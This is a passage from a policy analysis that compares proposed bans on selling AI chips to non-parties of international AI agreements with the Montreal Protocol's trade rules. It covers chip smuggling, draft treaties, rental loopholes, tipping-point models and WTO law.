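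Enforcement has been slow. The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, at least five months before NVIDIA stopped selling to it. In the Supermicro case, officials held up shipments to the front company long before prosecutors brought charges. Smugglers can also move to other countries. In May 2025, Carnegie predicted that controls on Southeast Asia would push the trade to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. Eighteen months later, the Bureau put Brazil on its list.

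NVIDIA has developed software that shows which country a chip is operating in. Tang and Tran report that it appears to work only on the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and that NVIDIA cannot use it to switch a chip off. Early versions of such location checks are accurate to within a few hundred miles, which could distinguish Beijing from Kuala Lumpur but not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres across the strait. Regulators could use the location data to decide which sites to visit first, and a chip that stopped reporting would be suspicious.

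The Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory, was moving through Congress in April 2026. The checks would do nothing about older chips already in China, and Epoch thinks H100s and similar models made up about half of what smugglers brought into the country in 2025.

### How chip smuggling compares with CFC smuggling

Chips are worth far more for their weight than CFCs. Based on the American market in 1987, CFCs cost about $1.40 per kilogram. If a server with eight H100s weighs 130 kilograms and the chips cost $31,000 each, it carries about $1,900 worth of chips per kilogram, more than a thousand times the CFC price. At the 1987 price, the 20,000 tonnes of CFCs that smugglers moved each year in the mid-1990s would have cost $28 million. Black-market prices were higher, but even at ten times that price the trade would have been worth about a ninth of the alleged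 Supermicro scheme. Chip smugglers can therefore pay for front companies, false records and bribes that would have used up a CFC smuggler's profit.

Chip controls are easier to enforce than CFC controls in one respect, because AI chips have fewer original sellers. CFC smugglers could buy from many factories in Russia, China and India, whereas nearly all smuggled AI chips come from NVIDIA and pass through a handful of server makers, which know their first buyer. American authorities cannot reach the dozens of dealers in China, but most of those dealers depend on someone outside China who can place a large order. The Supermicro case shows the limit of this advantage, because the people accused of diverting the servers worked for a company that was supposed to screen its customers.

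Officials can also count chips, because a maker can record each processor, whereas one cylinder of CFC-12 is the same as another. Investigators could therefore compare what Megaspeed imported with what NVIDIA found at its sites. But scientists could detect CFCs once they escaped into the air, as they did with the illegal CFC-11 from eastern China. Nothing comparable would reveal a few hundred smuggled chips in an ordinary building, so a chip agreement would depend much more on records and inspections.

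Chip smuggling differs from CFC smuggling most in demand. Demand for smuggled CFCs shrank as owners replaced their old refrigerators and cars, but buyers of AI chips want more each year. Smuggled chips also keep working for years, unlike a cylinder of coolant, which is soon empty. Reselling restricted American chips is legal in China, so the police there have no reason to look for them.

Legal supply can shrink the black market, as it seems to have done briefly in July 2025, when the US government allowed H20 sales again. An AI agreement could have the same effect by letting members buy chips on known terms. This would not reduce demand from non-parties, which would be the only buyers with a reason to smuggle chips for use at home, unless members wanted more chips than their caps allowed.

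## Draft agreements that would bar chip sales to non-parties

Several plans published since 2023 would allow chip sales only to states that accept limits on AI. American export controls do not require this of a buyer's government. The rule resembles Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, but the drafters took it mostly from nuclear treaties and Cold War export controls. The plans differ most on China's role. The most detailed draft would put China in charge alongside the United States, whereas two of the other plans would start with the United States and its allies.

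### A ban run by the United States and China

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 with a draft treaty on its website, and Scher and colleagues published a related draft agreement two months later. The two drafts have almost identical notes on chip sales, so on this point they are effectively one proposal.

Article VI of the November version forbids members to sell or transfer AI chips, or the machines for making them, unless a new technical body authorises and tracks the sale. The body would authorise some sales more readily than others, depending on the goods and the buyer.

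| Goods | Buyer in a member state | Buyer outside |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approved | Presumed refused |
| Machines for making AI chips | The agreement's Executive Council must approve by consensus | Presumed refused |
| Other chips at the 28-nanometre level or better, and the machines for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation |

The last row covers far more than AI chips, because the main processors in nearly all current phones and laptops are at least that advanced. A non-party would need the body's permission to buy parts for ordinary electronics, though the draft does not presume that the body would refuse. Needing that permission could put more pressure on a government than losing AI chips would.

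A presumption of refusal is weaker than a ban, although the notes in both drafts describe the rule as a ban on sales to non-parties. Article VI sets no conditions for an exception. Under the Montreal Protocol, a non-party could keep trading if it proved it complied with the limits, but a state that kept to the AI limits without joining would not be entitled to an exception. Taiwan would need separate treatment, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections.

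The Executive Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China. Each could veto the technical body's decisions and so block a sale. The two could also amend the agreement for all members, while other members could only recommend changes. Amendments to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, bind only the states that ratify them.

Membership would also be demanding. Members would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100s in a declared facility and accept continuous checks there. American and Chinese inspectors on the site would have to give written approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP, which takes 16 H100s about a week. A Brazilian company would therefore need approval from both countries' inspectors to train even a fairly small model.

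But staying out would be risky too. Given credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its systems, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. One reason to join, according to the drafters, is that members could own chips without facing such a response. States outside the Montreal Protocol risked only their trade, so if nearly every country joined this agreement, it would not show that a ban on chip sales was enough to persuade them.

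The two founders, the United States and China, would have to give up a great deal themselves. Scher and colleagues list the American lead in AI among the sacrifices, and accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. A similar bargain failed in 1946, when the Soviet Union rejected a plan under which the United States would have given up its nuclear weapons once an international authority controlled the technology. Scher and colleagues argue in reply that leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence would find the will to act. If they are right, the United States and China would join out of fear, and the ban on chip sales would be used to bring in other countries.

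### Members that might leave

The drafts treat machines more strictly than chips because a state could join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw. The drafters reason that a chip is useful for only a few years, but a factory could keep making new ones for much longer. Before approving a sale of machines, the Executive Council would have to assess whether the buyer might divert them or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues would also let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no member could build up a large stock before leaving.

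The argument about chips has a weakness, because a member could still use its old chips to exceed a fixed cap. By the drafters' figures, 100,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours, and 1,000 would reach it in about twelve days. A member that had bought its chips lawfully could therefore exceed the cap soon after expelling the inspectors.

The draft tries to prevent this through its terms for withdrawal. A member could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, a formula borrowed from arms control treaties. It would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with ninety days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before leaving, it would have to surrender or disable its larger clusters and its chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues say this last requirement goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

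They also doubt that such terms would hold. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and went on developing weapons despite United Nations sanctions. A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would have just as little reason to hand over its chips on the way out. The drafters mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the text:

- switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters
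- chips that stop working unless several members keep approving their licences
- placing important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew

The article on withdrawal does not explain how a state could return. A returning state would presumably join on the same terms as any other, but the council would have good reason to refuse it chipmaking machines.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

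Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which participating states would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country unless it complied with the safeguards of an International AI Agency. The model is Article III of the NPT, which ties nuclear exports to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The AI agency would help set the rules and monitor compliance, while the exporting states would withhold chips from countries that did not comply.

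The participating states could reassess an excluded country if it came into compliance. But Belfield sets no deadline for the reassessment and provides no right of appeal, so a government that had changed its laws would still depend on the goodwill of its suppliers.

Barring only bulk chip sales would spare universities and small companies. This would suit a high cap on training, because exceeding it would take many thousands of chips, but not the much lower cap that Scher and colleagues propose.

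Belfield would introduce the ban on chip sales to non-parties last. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies, including NVIDIA and TSMC. They would then add audits and on-chip security features. The nuclear rules also came in stages. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 and agreed on the NPT about a decade later, but did not settle standard inspection terms until the early 1970s. An AI agency that began work in 2027 and moved at the same pace would not have its inspection rules until about 2040.

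The chip trade may be easier to control than the nuclear one. Belfield cites a finding that each type of dual-use equipment on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three companies. An agreement could therefore work with only a few exporting governments, at least until China can export advanced chips in quantity.

Belfield sees political drawbacks to this arrangement. Critics of the NPT object that it lets some states have a dangerous technology and forbids it to others, and a chip agreement could provoke the same complaint. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips but had no effective rules for advanced AI when Belfield wrote, might resent losing access. China might see the agreement as a hostile act. Belfield answers that American controls already denied China advanced chips, while the agreement would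 at least offer a way to get them. That answer was reasonable in September 2024, the paper's date, but the United States has since created a legal way to sell some chips to China, which makes the offer less attractive.

Belfield's claim that chip diversion is relatively small is also hard to reconcile with later estimates of smuggling into China.

Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, partly because the two sides distrust each other and the allies fear espionage. Such a group could prevent compute havens from forming in countries without a chip industry, but it could not hold China to a cap because China makes its own chips.

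### Certified countries and shared benefits

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains ideas that the 2025 drafts use less. It proposed an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt minimum standards for AI and show that it could enforce them. Certified countries could then refuse to export AI chips to uncertified countries, and refuse to import goods made with the help of AI from those countries.

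The import rule would be hard to enforce because a customs officer cannot see whether AI from an uncertified country helped to design a car. The same problem led the ozone parties to reject a ban on goods made with CFCs. The export rule is more practical, since AI chips are easy to recognise and come from few sellers.

But a country might adopt all the standards, receive a certificate and still be unable to buy chips. Trager and colleagues expect that exporting states would still have other reasons to refuse a sale, including geopolitical ones. This risk would make certification less attractive to America's rivals. A country that failed an assessment could presumably regain its certificate by meeting the standards.

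The plan is modelled on the organisations that set standards for civil aviation, shipping and controls on money laundering. The United States checks whether other countries meet international aviation safety standards and can bar their airlines if they do not. The MARPOL convention on shipping is enforced in a similar way, through access to ports.

Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments are often reluctant to punish a state that breaks an agreement, since each would prefer others to bear the burden. Under this rule, a country that kept selling chips to an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate.

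This would make the agreement harder to launch, and it might also fail suddenly. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others might follow until only a weaker agreement, or none, remained. In the tipping model, this would happen if departures reduced membership below the tipping point. The Montreal Protocol never faced this danger, because no large producer left.

Trager and colleagues support trade measures by citing a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with enforcement tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. The finding is encouraging but not conclusive, because governments may accept such enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so if a government moved its largest training runs into a military programme, the certificate would not apply to them.

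*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes combining a ban on chip sales to non-members with rewards for members. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most states willing to accept the terms could join. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and coordinate export controls on chips and cloud computing. They would negotiate common standards, and experts from a central organisation and other member states would check each member's compliance. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software. O'Keefe gives no procedure for readmission.

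The benefits would go mainly to poorer members and could include cheap access to AI models, a reserved share of computing capacity, or cash. They would help compensate these countries for the burden of regulation, as the Multilateral Fund did for the cost of giving up CFCs. O'Keefe notes that some people in developing countries think similar promises by the IAEA have fallen short, and would let the recipients lead in defining their needs. But a state might accept chips or trained models, then leave the agreement and keep them. Donors could avoid this by giving remote access, which they can end.

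O'Keefe doubts how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds, because AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Governments might also enforce the rules less strictly on their own leading companies, or build advanced systems themselves. If China built an independent chip industry, the plan would be "seriously weakened" unless the members admitted China. That industry has grown a lot since O'Keefe wrote this in July 2024.

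### A bill in the US Congress

Two members of the US Congress have proposed such a rule, but no government appears to have done so as of December 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers and the effects of data centres. It would also require the Commerce Secretary to prohibit exports of chips and other computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws.

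The bill would create a national law, with no treaty for other countries to sign. A country could qualify by changing its own laws, and one that had lost its supply could regain it the same way. The bill does not define "comparable," so the Commerce Secretary would presumably judge which laws met that standard.

Meeting the test could be difficult. The American laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, but also share the economic gains with workers, protect electricity customers and create union jobs. A country might regulate dangerous AI strictly and still fail because it subsidised its data centres. The ban would also begin as soon as the bill became law, before the United States had passed the laws it was asking others to match. Nearly every country, including close allies, would probably lose its chip supply at once, without the notice that the ozone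 treaty gave non-parties.

In one respect, the bill is closer to the Montreal Protocol than current export controls are, because it would restrict data centres in the United States as well as other countries' chip supplies. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), says the export ban would stop a global race to build dangerous AI.

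PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* reports that most lawmakers in both parties have rejected a moratorium. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed with the interior secretary's warning that it would amount to surrendering to China. The export ban only partly answers this concern, because it would end legal sales of American chips to China, but Huawei could keep producing its own while data center construction in the United States was paused. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

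The sponsors also quote two heads of AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did. In the quoted remarks, neither mentioned chip supply as a way to influence other countries.

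### The precedents the drafters chose

| Plan | Who may buy chips | Who decides | Way back in | Precedents named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Members | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Not specified | NPT, Chemical Weapons Convention, Western export controls in the Cold War, Nuclear Suppliers Group, US chip controls |
| Belfield | States that comply with an AI agency's safeguards | The agency monitors and the exporting states decide | Comply, then wait for reassessment | Mainly Article III of the NPT |
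| Trager and colleagues | Certified states, unless the exporter has other objections | An international organisation certifies and each exporter applies the ban | Meet the standards | Aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies |
| O'Keefe | Members | Members, with a central organisation | Not specified | NPT, IAEA, Western export controls in the Cold War |
| Senate bill | Countries with comparable laws | Presumably the Commerce Secretary | Pass such laws | None |

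None of these plans names the Montreal Protocol as a model for its rule on chip sales. Scher and colleagues mention it, but as an example of a treaty that led Congress to restrict American companies by amending the Clean Air Act. O'Keefe does not mention it, and Belfield leaves it out of the list of precedents for the Secure Chips Agreement.

A good reason to look to the NPT instead of the Montreal Protocol is that NPT members may keep using nuclear material for peaceful purposes under inspection, much as members of an AI agreement could keep using chips. The Montreal Protocol's parties were giving up CFCs. Inspectors under an AI agreement would also have a task similar to that of nuclear inspectors, distinguishing permitted uses of the same equipment from forbidden ones.

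The Cold War export controls are a weaker guide to persuading countries to join an agreement. Through a committee called CoCom, Western governments withheld military and industrial goods, including semiconductors, from communist countries. They treated these countries as rivals and did not offer them membership, so CoCom is a precedent only for coordinating several exporters.

Almost every state belongs to the NPT, but Scher and colleagues point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving. They consider one superintelligence built outside the agreement as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By that standard the NPT's record would count as a failure, so their draft allows members to use force as well as withhold chips.

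## Article 4 rewritten for AI chips

None of the draft AI agreements bases its chip sales rule on the Montreal Protocol, but most of Article 4 can be rewritten for chips clause by clause. The table below starts from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's current text and adds the counting rule from Article 3.

| Ozone treaty | Version for AI chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on buying the chemicals from non-parties (paragraph 1) | Members may not buy AI chips from non-parties or rent computing power there | A trained model can return over the internet |
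| Ban on selling them to non-parties (paragraph 2) | Members may not sell AI chips to non-parties | Smuggling pays well, and chips last for years |
| Exports to non-parties count as the seller's own consumption (Article 3) | Chips sold to non-parties count towards the seller's own compute cap | Several states share in making each chip |
| Parties discourage exports of technology (paragraph 5) | Members may not sell chipmaking machines or share certain research | Published research reaches everyone |
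| No new public credit or subsidy for chemical plants (paragraph 6) | No public finance for chip factories or data centres | Rich host states can pay for themselves |
| Exemption for technology that cuts emissions (paragraph 7) | Exemption for monitoring equipment, and perhaps for chips that cannot train large models | Owners may be able to undo the limits |
| Non-parties that comply may trade (paragraph 8) | A host state that keeps to the caps and accepts inspection may buy chips | It could stop complying and keep the chips |
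| A state is a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted (paragraph 9) | A state that rejects a new, lower cap loses its supply | The cap would have to fall every year |

### Selling chips and renting them abroad

Article 4 banned imports first because the negotiators in 1987 feared that factories outside the treaty would sell back to members. For chips, the export ban matters more, since nearly every state outside an agreement would be a buyer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) outlines a system in which members would share a list of restricted countries, and a sale to any country on it would in effect need a licence from an international authority. The paper also warns that such controls are hard to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement.

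A licence governs the sale of a chip but little that happens afterwards. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), present controls do not by themselves allow officials to verify who uses a chip or detect its diversion through another country. They also cannot stop a buyer from renting equivalent computing power or combining many slower chips. To tackle diversion, Belfield proposes a chain of custody that records who is responsible for each chip. The last recorded holder is accountable for a missing chip, so every company in the chain has a reason to check its customers. Random audits would probably be enough to catch a large diversion, because training a leading model takes so many chips.

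An import ban on chips would affect few non-parties, since hardly any could make them. A ban on renting computing power in non-parties is closer to the ozone rule. A non-party that rented out computing power would depend on foreign customers, as a relocated CFC plant would have, and parties could forbid their own companies to use it. Large companies would find it hard to hide the payments, but a small developer might be able to hide them and download the finished model without going through customs. Bans on products that contain chips or were made using them would add little, because the sales ban already covers a server full of chips and nobody can tell whether a non-party's AI helped to design a car.

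### Charging exports to the seller's cap

Under the ozone treaty, each tonne of CFCs sold to a non-party counted against the seller's own limit. A chip agreement could copy this rule only if it capped the computing power each member holds. The draft by Scher and colleagues caps individual training runs, so selling a chip abroad would not count against its limits.

Suppose a member's cap is the equivalent of one million H100s and it sells 200,000 to a non-party. It could then keep only 800,000 at home. If the buyer joined, those chips would count towards the buyer's cap instead, and the seller could again hold one million. Sellers would therefore press their customers to join, as the ozone negotiators intended.

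The charge would have to last much longer than it did for CFCs. The ozone limits applied to each year separately, which made sense for a chemical that customers used up. If chips counted only in the year of sale, this member could sell 200,000 every year, and after five years outsiders would have a million. If each chip counted until someone proved it had been destroyed, the same sales would use up the seller's whole cap. Scher and colleagues already treat broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed.

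Negotiators would also have to decide which state to charge when several help make a chip. If they charged the state where the chip is manufactured, Taiwan would bear nearly all of the charge, and American companies could sell abroad without burdening American developers. Charging the home state of the company that sells the chip would put pressure on the government best able to stop the sale.

The same rule could discourage smuggling. If missing chips counted against the home state of their last recorded holder, a government that neglected enforcement would leave its own developers with less computing power.

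The counting rule discourages sales by deducting them from the seller's own allowance, but it does not forbid them, so it suits a high cap. A seller might give up 120 H100s of its allowance for a good price, and that is enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days.

### Machines, research and data-centre finance

The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts the sharing of knowledge as well as sales of chipmaking machines. Members may not fund, teach, publish or otherwise share prohibited research, which could include more efficient chip designs and ways of training a model across scattered sites. Anyone can read a published paper, so this rule would have to stop researchers in member states from sharing such work at all, and could not withhold it only from non-parties.

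The Montreal Protocol's rule on public money covers plants that produce the chemicals. A chip version would also have to cover data centres, which only use the chips. Data centres also need power supplies, cooling and network equipment, which Scher and colleagues include in their definition of "AI hardware", but their rule on sales covers only chips and the machines that make them. Members could refuse export credit and loan guarantees for all of this hardware. That would hurt a host state that has to borrow, but would hardly affect Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates.

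Article 4 exempts technology that reduces emissions. The equivalent for AI chips would be to exempt equipment that helps inspectors, and perhaps chips that can run finished models but not train new ones. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does. Belfield therefore suggests that members could sell chips with limited connections to states barred from buying ordinary ones.

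The idea has a poor record so far, since DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model on H800s even though NVIDIA had slowed those chips' connections. A treaty would need a much tighter limit that buyers could not undo. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass the security features of current chips, and in late 2025 they expected secure ones to take another two to five years to develop.

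### A host state that accepts inspection

To qualify under a chip version of paragraph 8, a non-party would have to keep to the caps, declare its data centres, admit inspectors and refuse to resell chips to other non-parties. The duties Scher and colleagues set for members could serve as the test. A member must register every cluster larger than 16 H100s within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

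Besides Taiwan, which could not join in the usual way, this arrangement might suit a government that accepts limits on AI but objects to a treaty that gives the United States and China vetoes.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could safely grant exemptions a year at a time, because a country that stopped complying would soon run out of CFCs. But a state hosting AI chips could comply for a year, buy 100,000 of them, and then expel the inspectors and keep using the chips. An exemption for chips should therefore bind the host for as long as the chips work. Belfield suggests one way to enforce this: a component that slows or stops the chip unless members keep renewing its digital certificate. Until such chips exist, members would have to rely on the host's promise or sell the host only a few chips at a time.

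Many governments might find inspection harder to accept than the caps. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to inspectors held up arms control during the Cold War. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors might only check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring.

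### Caps that keep falling

Under the ozone treaty, states had to ratify amendments that added chemicals, but they did not have to ratify tighter limits on chemicals already covered. The OECD explains that these limits bound every party six months after a meeting adopted them.

An AI agreement would depend heavily on this quicker procedure, because the cap might have to fall by a factor of three each year to keep up with better training methods. If every cut needed ratification, members would soon have different caps, and exporters would have to treat some of them as non-parties. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it. This is fast enough, but a host state that joined would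 be accepting future limits without a vote on them.

### Chips that a sales ban does not reach

Chips that non-parties already own would keep working for years after a sales ban began. Suppose a host state has 50,000 H100s when the ban begins, and a tenth of those still working fail each year. After five years, about 29,500 would still work, and together they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in four days.

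Members could shorten the chips' working life by withholding spare parts and software updates. They could also let a host state keep its chips, subject to inspection, if it joined. If a state refused, members would struggle to find its smaller sites. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether sites with 1,000 chips could be found, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Governments can use sales records and police powers at home, but abroad they would depend on satellites, informants and spies.

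Consumer processors are another gap. AI chips can't be sharply distinguished from powerful graphics cards for video games, so Scher and colleagues restrict clusters by their total speed and memory. Very few individuals own computing power equal to 16 H100s, so gamers would be unaffected. But a non-party would have no duty to look for people who connected graphics cards into a larger system. If a card ran a tenth as fast as an H100, 1,200 of them would have the combined rated speed of 120 H100s, although slow connections would waste much of it.

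A ban that closed this gap would have to cover ordinary graphics cards. Belfield would exempt them and restrict only the best data-centre chips, which are less than 1 per cent of chips made with the most advanced processes. This keeps the ban narrow, but it works only with a cap too high to reach in practice with graphics cards.

### Chips rented from member states

A company in a non-party can use AI chips without importing any by renting chips located in a member state, which was not possible with CFCs. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* would allow this because the chips would be in monitored data centres, where the caps apply to every customer. They add that members could go further and stop non-parties from renting chips, or even from using finished models over the internet.

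American policy depends more on who the customer is. The export-control office BIS (2026) says its November rule on data centres that rent to Chinese-owned companies brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. That is reasonable for a policy meant to deny computing power to particular countries, but an agreement meant to prevent dangerous training could let the same companies rent as much as they wanted for permitted work.

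Rented chips are in some ways easier to supervise than sold ones. Tang and Tran point out that cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing and can cut a customer off. But customers can split a large job among many accounts. Some experts Tang and Tran consulted thought that if a job could run on about ten clusters, the threshold for checks might have to be ten times lower.

Monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so a developer would have to split a 10²⁴ FLOP run into a hundred pieces to avoid it. Cloud companies would have to compare payments, identities and timing across accounts to link the pieces, and most of the customers they examined would be doing nothing wrong.

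Tang and Tran also expect strict rules to shift some demand elsewhere. If renting became harder, companies might buy smuggled chips instead, and if countries defined remote access differently, customers would go to the most permissive country. Members would need a common definition to prevent the second problem.

Generous rental weakens the incentive to join, because a non-party that could rent all the computing power it needed would lose little from the sales ban. But it would still lack data centres of its own, which a government may want for secrecy or independence, and members could end the rentals whenever they chose. Members could also preserve some of the incentive by renting to non-parties only for certain purposes, such as medical research.

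### A product that members want to keep

The ozone bans got easier to maintain as substitutes for CFCs arrived, often sooner and at lower cost than expected, because members gave up less by refusing to trade in CFCs. According to the OECD, DuPont estimated in 1989 that methods using no fluorocarbons would replace 32 per cent of CFCs by 2000, and in 1993 it raised that estimate to 49 per cent. Texas Instruments redesigned its electronics manufacturing and saved more than $300,000 a year in cleaning costs.

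Buyers were turning away from products that used CFCs. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, but the Chinese firms that switched to CFC-free technology exported more. The OECD says this helped persuade China to bring its phase-out forward by five years. Buyers of AI services have no comparable reason to prefer a company that used less computing power.

Demand for chips would not fade as demand for CFCs did. For as long as the agreement lasted, members' companies would lose sales to outsiders, and customs officers would have to keep looking for smuggled chips.

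### The tipping point for host states

Barrett and Dannenberg's formula can illustrate how these differences would affect a host state's choice. The numbers are invented, so they show only the direction of each effect. The earlier example had eleven countries, and accepting the limits brought a country a net loss of 3 (α − β). A member gained 0.1 from each outsider (a − b), and an outsider lost 0.6 from each member (b − d). These values put the tipping point at 4.

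A member that refuses to sell chips loses money on each outsider instead of gaining. If the lost sales cost it 0.1 per outsider, a − b becomes −0.1:

k = [3 − (−0.1 × 10)] / [0.6 − (−0.1)] = 4 / 0.7 ≈ 5.7

A country would now benefit from joining only if it expected six others to join, instead of five. This calculation departs from the model's assumption that a is larger than b, and it treats every member as a chip exporter. For a host state with no chips to sell, a − b would be about zero and the tipping point would be 5.

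Another source of supply would do more damage. Suppose that a − b is 0.1 again, but outsiders can buy Chinese chips or rent what they need, so they lose only 0.25 from each member's ban. Even the last country outside would then lose only 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 by staying out, but 3 by joining. The formula gives a tipping point of 13.3, but there are only ten other countries, so no country would ever be better off joining.

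| Case | Tipping point | With a payment of 1 to each country that joins |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 4 | 2 |
| Members lose chip sales (a − b = −0.1) | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Outsiders have another supply (b − d = 0.25) | None | 6.7 |

In this example, the ban alone can no longer get everyone to join once other supplies replace half of what an outsider would lose. Payments can make up the difference, so a chip agreement would depend more on them as China's exports or the rental market grew.

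The formula gives every member equal weight, which suits chips poorly. A host state cut off by American, Taiwanese and Korean companies would lose most of its supply, whether or not Brazil had joined. Nearly all the pressure on host states to join would come from the few supplying states, and other members would add little. A minimum participation clause for chips should therefore name those states or require members to account for a set share of world production. Once the supplying states had joined, host states would have little reason to wait for one another.

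### What could replace the Multilateral Fund

Scher and colleagues do not propose payments like those that helped bring India and China into the ozone treaty. They expect states to join a chip agreement once governments understand the dangers of AI, and would encourage them with security, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions.

A fund could pay to move small clusters into monitored buildings, train officials and compensate owners. For many host states, though, the larger loss would be the AI industry they might have built, and its value is much harder to estimate than the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Free computing time in member states would be closer in kind to what they were giving up.

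Giving each of a hundred countries an allowance equal to 1,000 H100s would take 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. At 2025 prices they would cost $3.1 billion, not counting buildings and electricity. The Multilateral Fund paid out $3.9 billion in its first 35 years. Because the chips would need replacing every few years, the programme would cost considerably more than the Fund over the same period. However, members could stop the allowance as soon as a country left.

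The OECD found that some countries quickly acquired capacity to make ozone-depleting chemicals so that they could claim more compensation from the Fund. Paying host states for each chip they gave up would likewise reward them for stockpiling before they joined. An allowance based on population or income would avoid this.

Free computing time would mean little to rich host states such as the United Arab Emirates, which can buy their own chips if someone will sell to them. They would probably care more about secure supplies and a say in the rules. China already limits how many foreign chips its companies import, so it is unlikely to accept inspectors in return for more of them. It would find a cap on American developers more attractive.

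### If the United States or China stays out

Without the United States, a sales ban would fail, because American companies could sell finished chips to anyone. The other supplying states would also struggle to impose a ban if the United States opposed it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) explains that a foreign company may lose access to American software, customers and banks if the United States blacklists it.

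The effect of China staying out would depend on the cap. Huawei cannot meet demand at home, so every chip China exported would be one fewer for its own developers. A host state that wanted to compete with the leading developers would need tens of thousands of chips, which China could hardly spare today. But a few hundred would be enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and China could supply that many to any government it wanted to please. As Chinese production grew, China could export enough chips to undermine the higher caps too.

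China's absence would also make membership a greater disadvantage for the United States, which would be limiting its own developers while China's carried on. Belfield insists that safeguards others ignore should not hold back democratic allies. An agreement among those allies would therefore probably set caps that let their developers stay ahead of China, which would rule out the halt that Scher and colleagues want.

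### Whether trade law allows a ban

Two rules of GATT, the trade agreement that binds members of the World Trade Organization, restrict bans on chip sales. Under Article I, a government that grants an advantage to imports from or exports to one country must grant it to all members. Article XI forbids most bans and quotas on trade. If the United States sold H100s to Japan but refused to sell them to Brazil because Brazil had not joined an agreement, it would break both rules unless an exception applied. GATT covers only goods, so a refusal to rent out chips would fall under a separate agreement on services.

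The ozone bans had the same problem, and their defenders relied on Article XX(b), the exception for measures necessary to protect life or health. The OECD lists several features of the Protocol that would have helped in a dispute. Scientific assessments and broad international agreement supported the Protocol, and the trade bans were only one part of a larger set of policies. The Protocol also exempted non-parties that complied with its rules, so it did not discriminate based on membership alone.

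A chip agreement could copy the last of these by exempting host states that accept inspection. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no such clause, and that omission would weaken its members' case. Caps on members' own developers would help show that the ban was not disguised protection for their industries.

Governments would disagree over whether a ban is "necessary", as well as over how dangerous AI is. The OECD notes that earlier trade panels did not accept a measure as necessary if the government could reasonably have used one more consistent with GATT. A non-party could argue that members should sell it chips with location checks or slow connections instead of refusing to sell any.

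Article XXI, the security exception, leaves governments more freedom. It allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or comes in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that no panel may review such a decision.

A World Trade Organization panel rejected that view in 2019, in a case Ukraine brought over Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia. The panel ruled that the exception is not entirely "self-judging", as Völkerrechtsblog explains, but left governments wide discretion. It accepted that relations between Russia and Ukraine amounted to an emergency and upheld the restrictions.

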